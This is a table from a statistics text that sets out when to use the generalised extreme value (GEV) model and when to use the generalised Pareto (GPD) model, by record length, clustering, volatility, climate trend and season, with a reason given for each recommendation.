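| The record contains only yearly maxima | GEV, or the hybrid-Hill estimator for a clear power law | The other large values are missing |
| Complete record shorter than about 50 years, with at least two independent exceedances a year | GPD | The extra data reduce the variance substantially |
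| Record of 100 years or more with a clearly bounded tail | GEV | Its bias is smaller and the variance is already low |
| Record of about 200 years with ξ near zero | Either | Their errors are nearly equal |
| Quantile of a single day in a clustered series | GPD fitted to all exceedances | It needs no estimate of θ |
| Return level in a clustered series | GEV for a long record, GPD with an estimated θ for a short one | The GEV needs no θ, but a short record has too few maxima |
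| Tomorrow's loss in a changing market | GPD fitted to standardised residuals | It follows current volatility and keeps the heavy tail |
| Yearly maxima that change with the climate | GEV with a covariate, or the Poisson process with the same parameters | One coefficient can describe the trend |
| Risk that differs by season | GPD with seasonal thresholds | Yearly maxima hide the season |
| GPD estimates that change greatly with the threshold | Both models, with the full range of estimates | The data do not determine the tail well |
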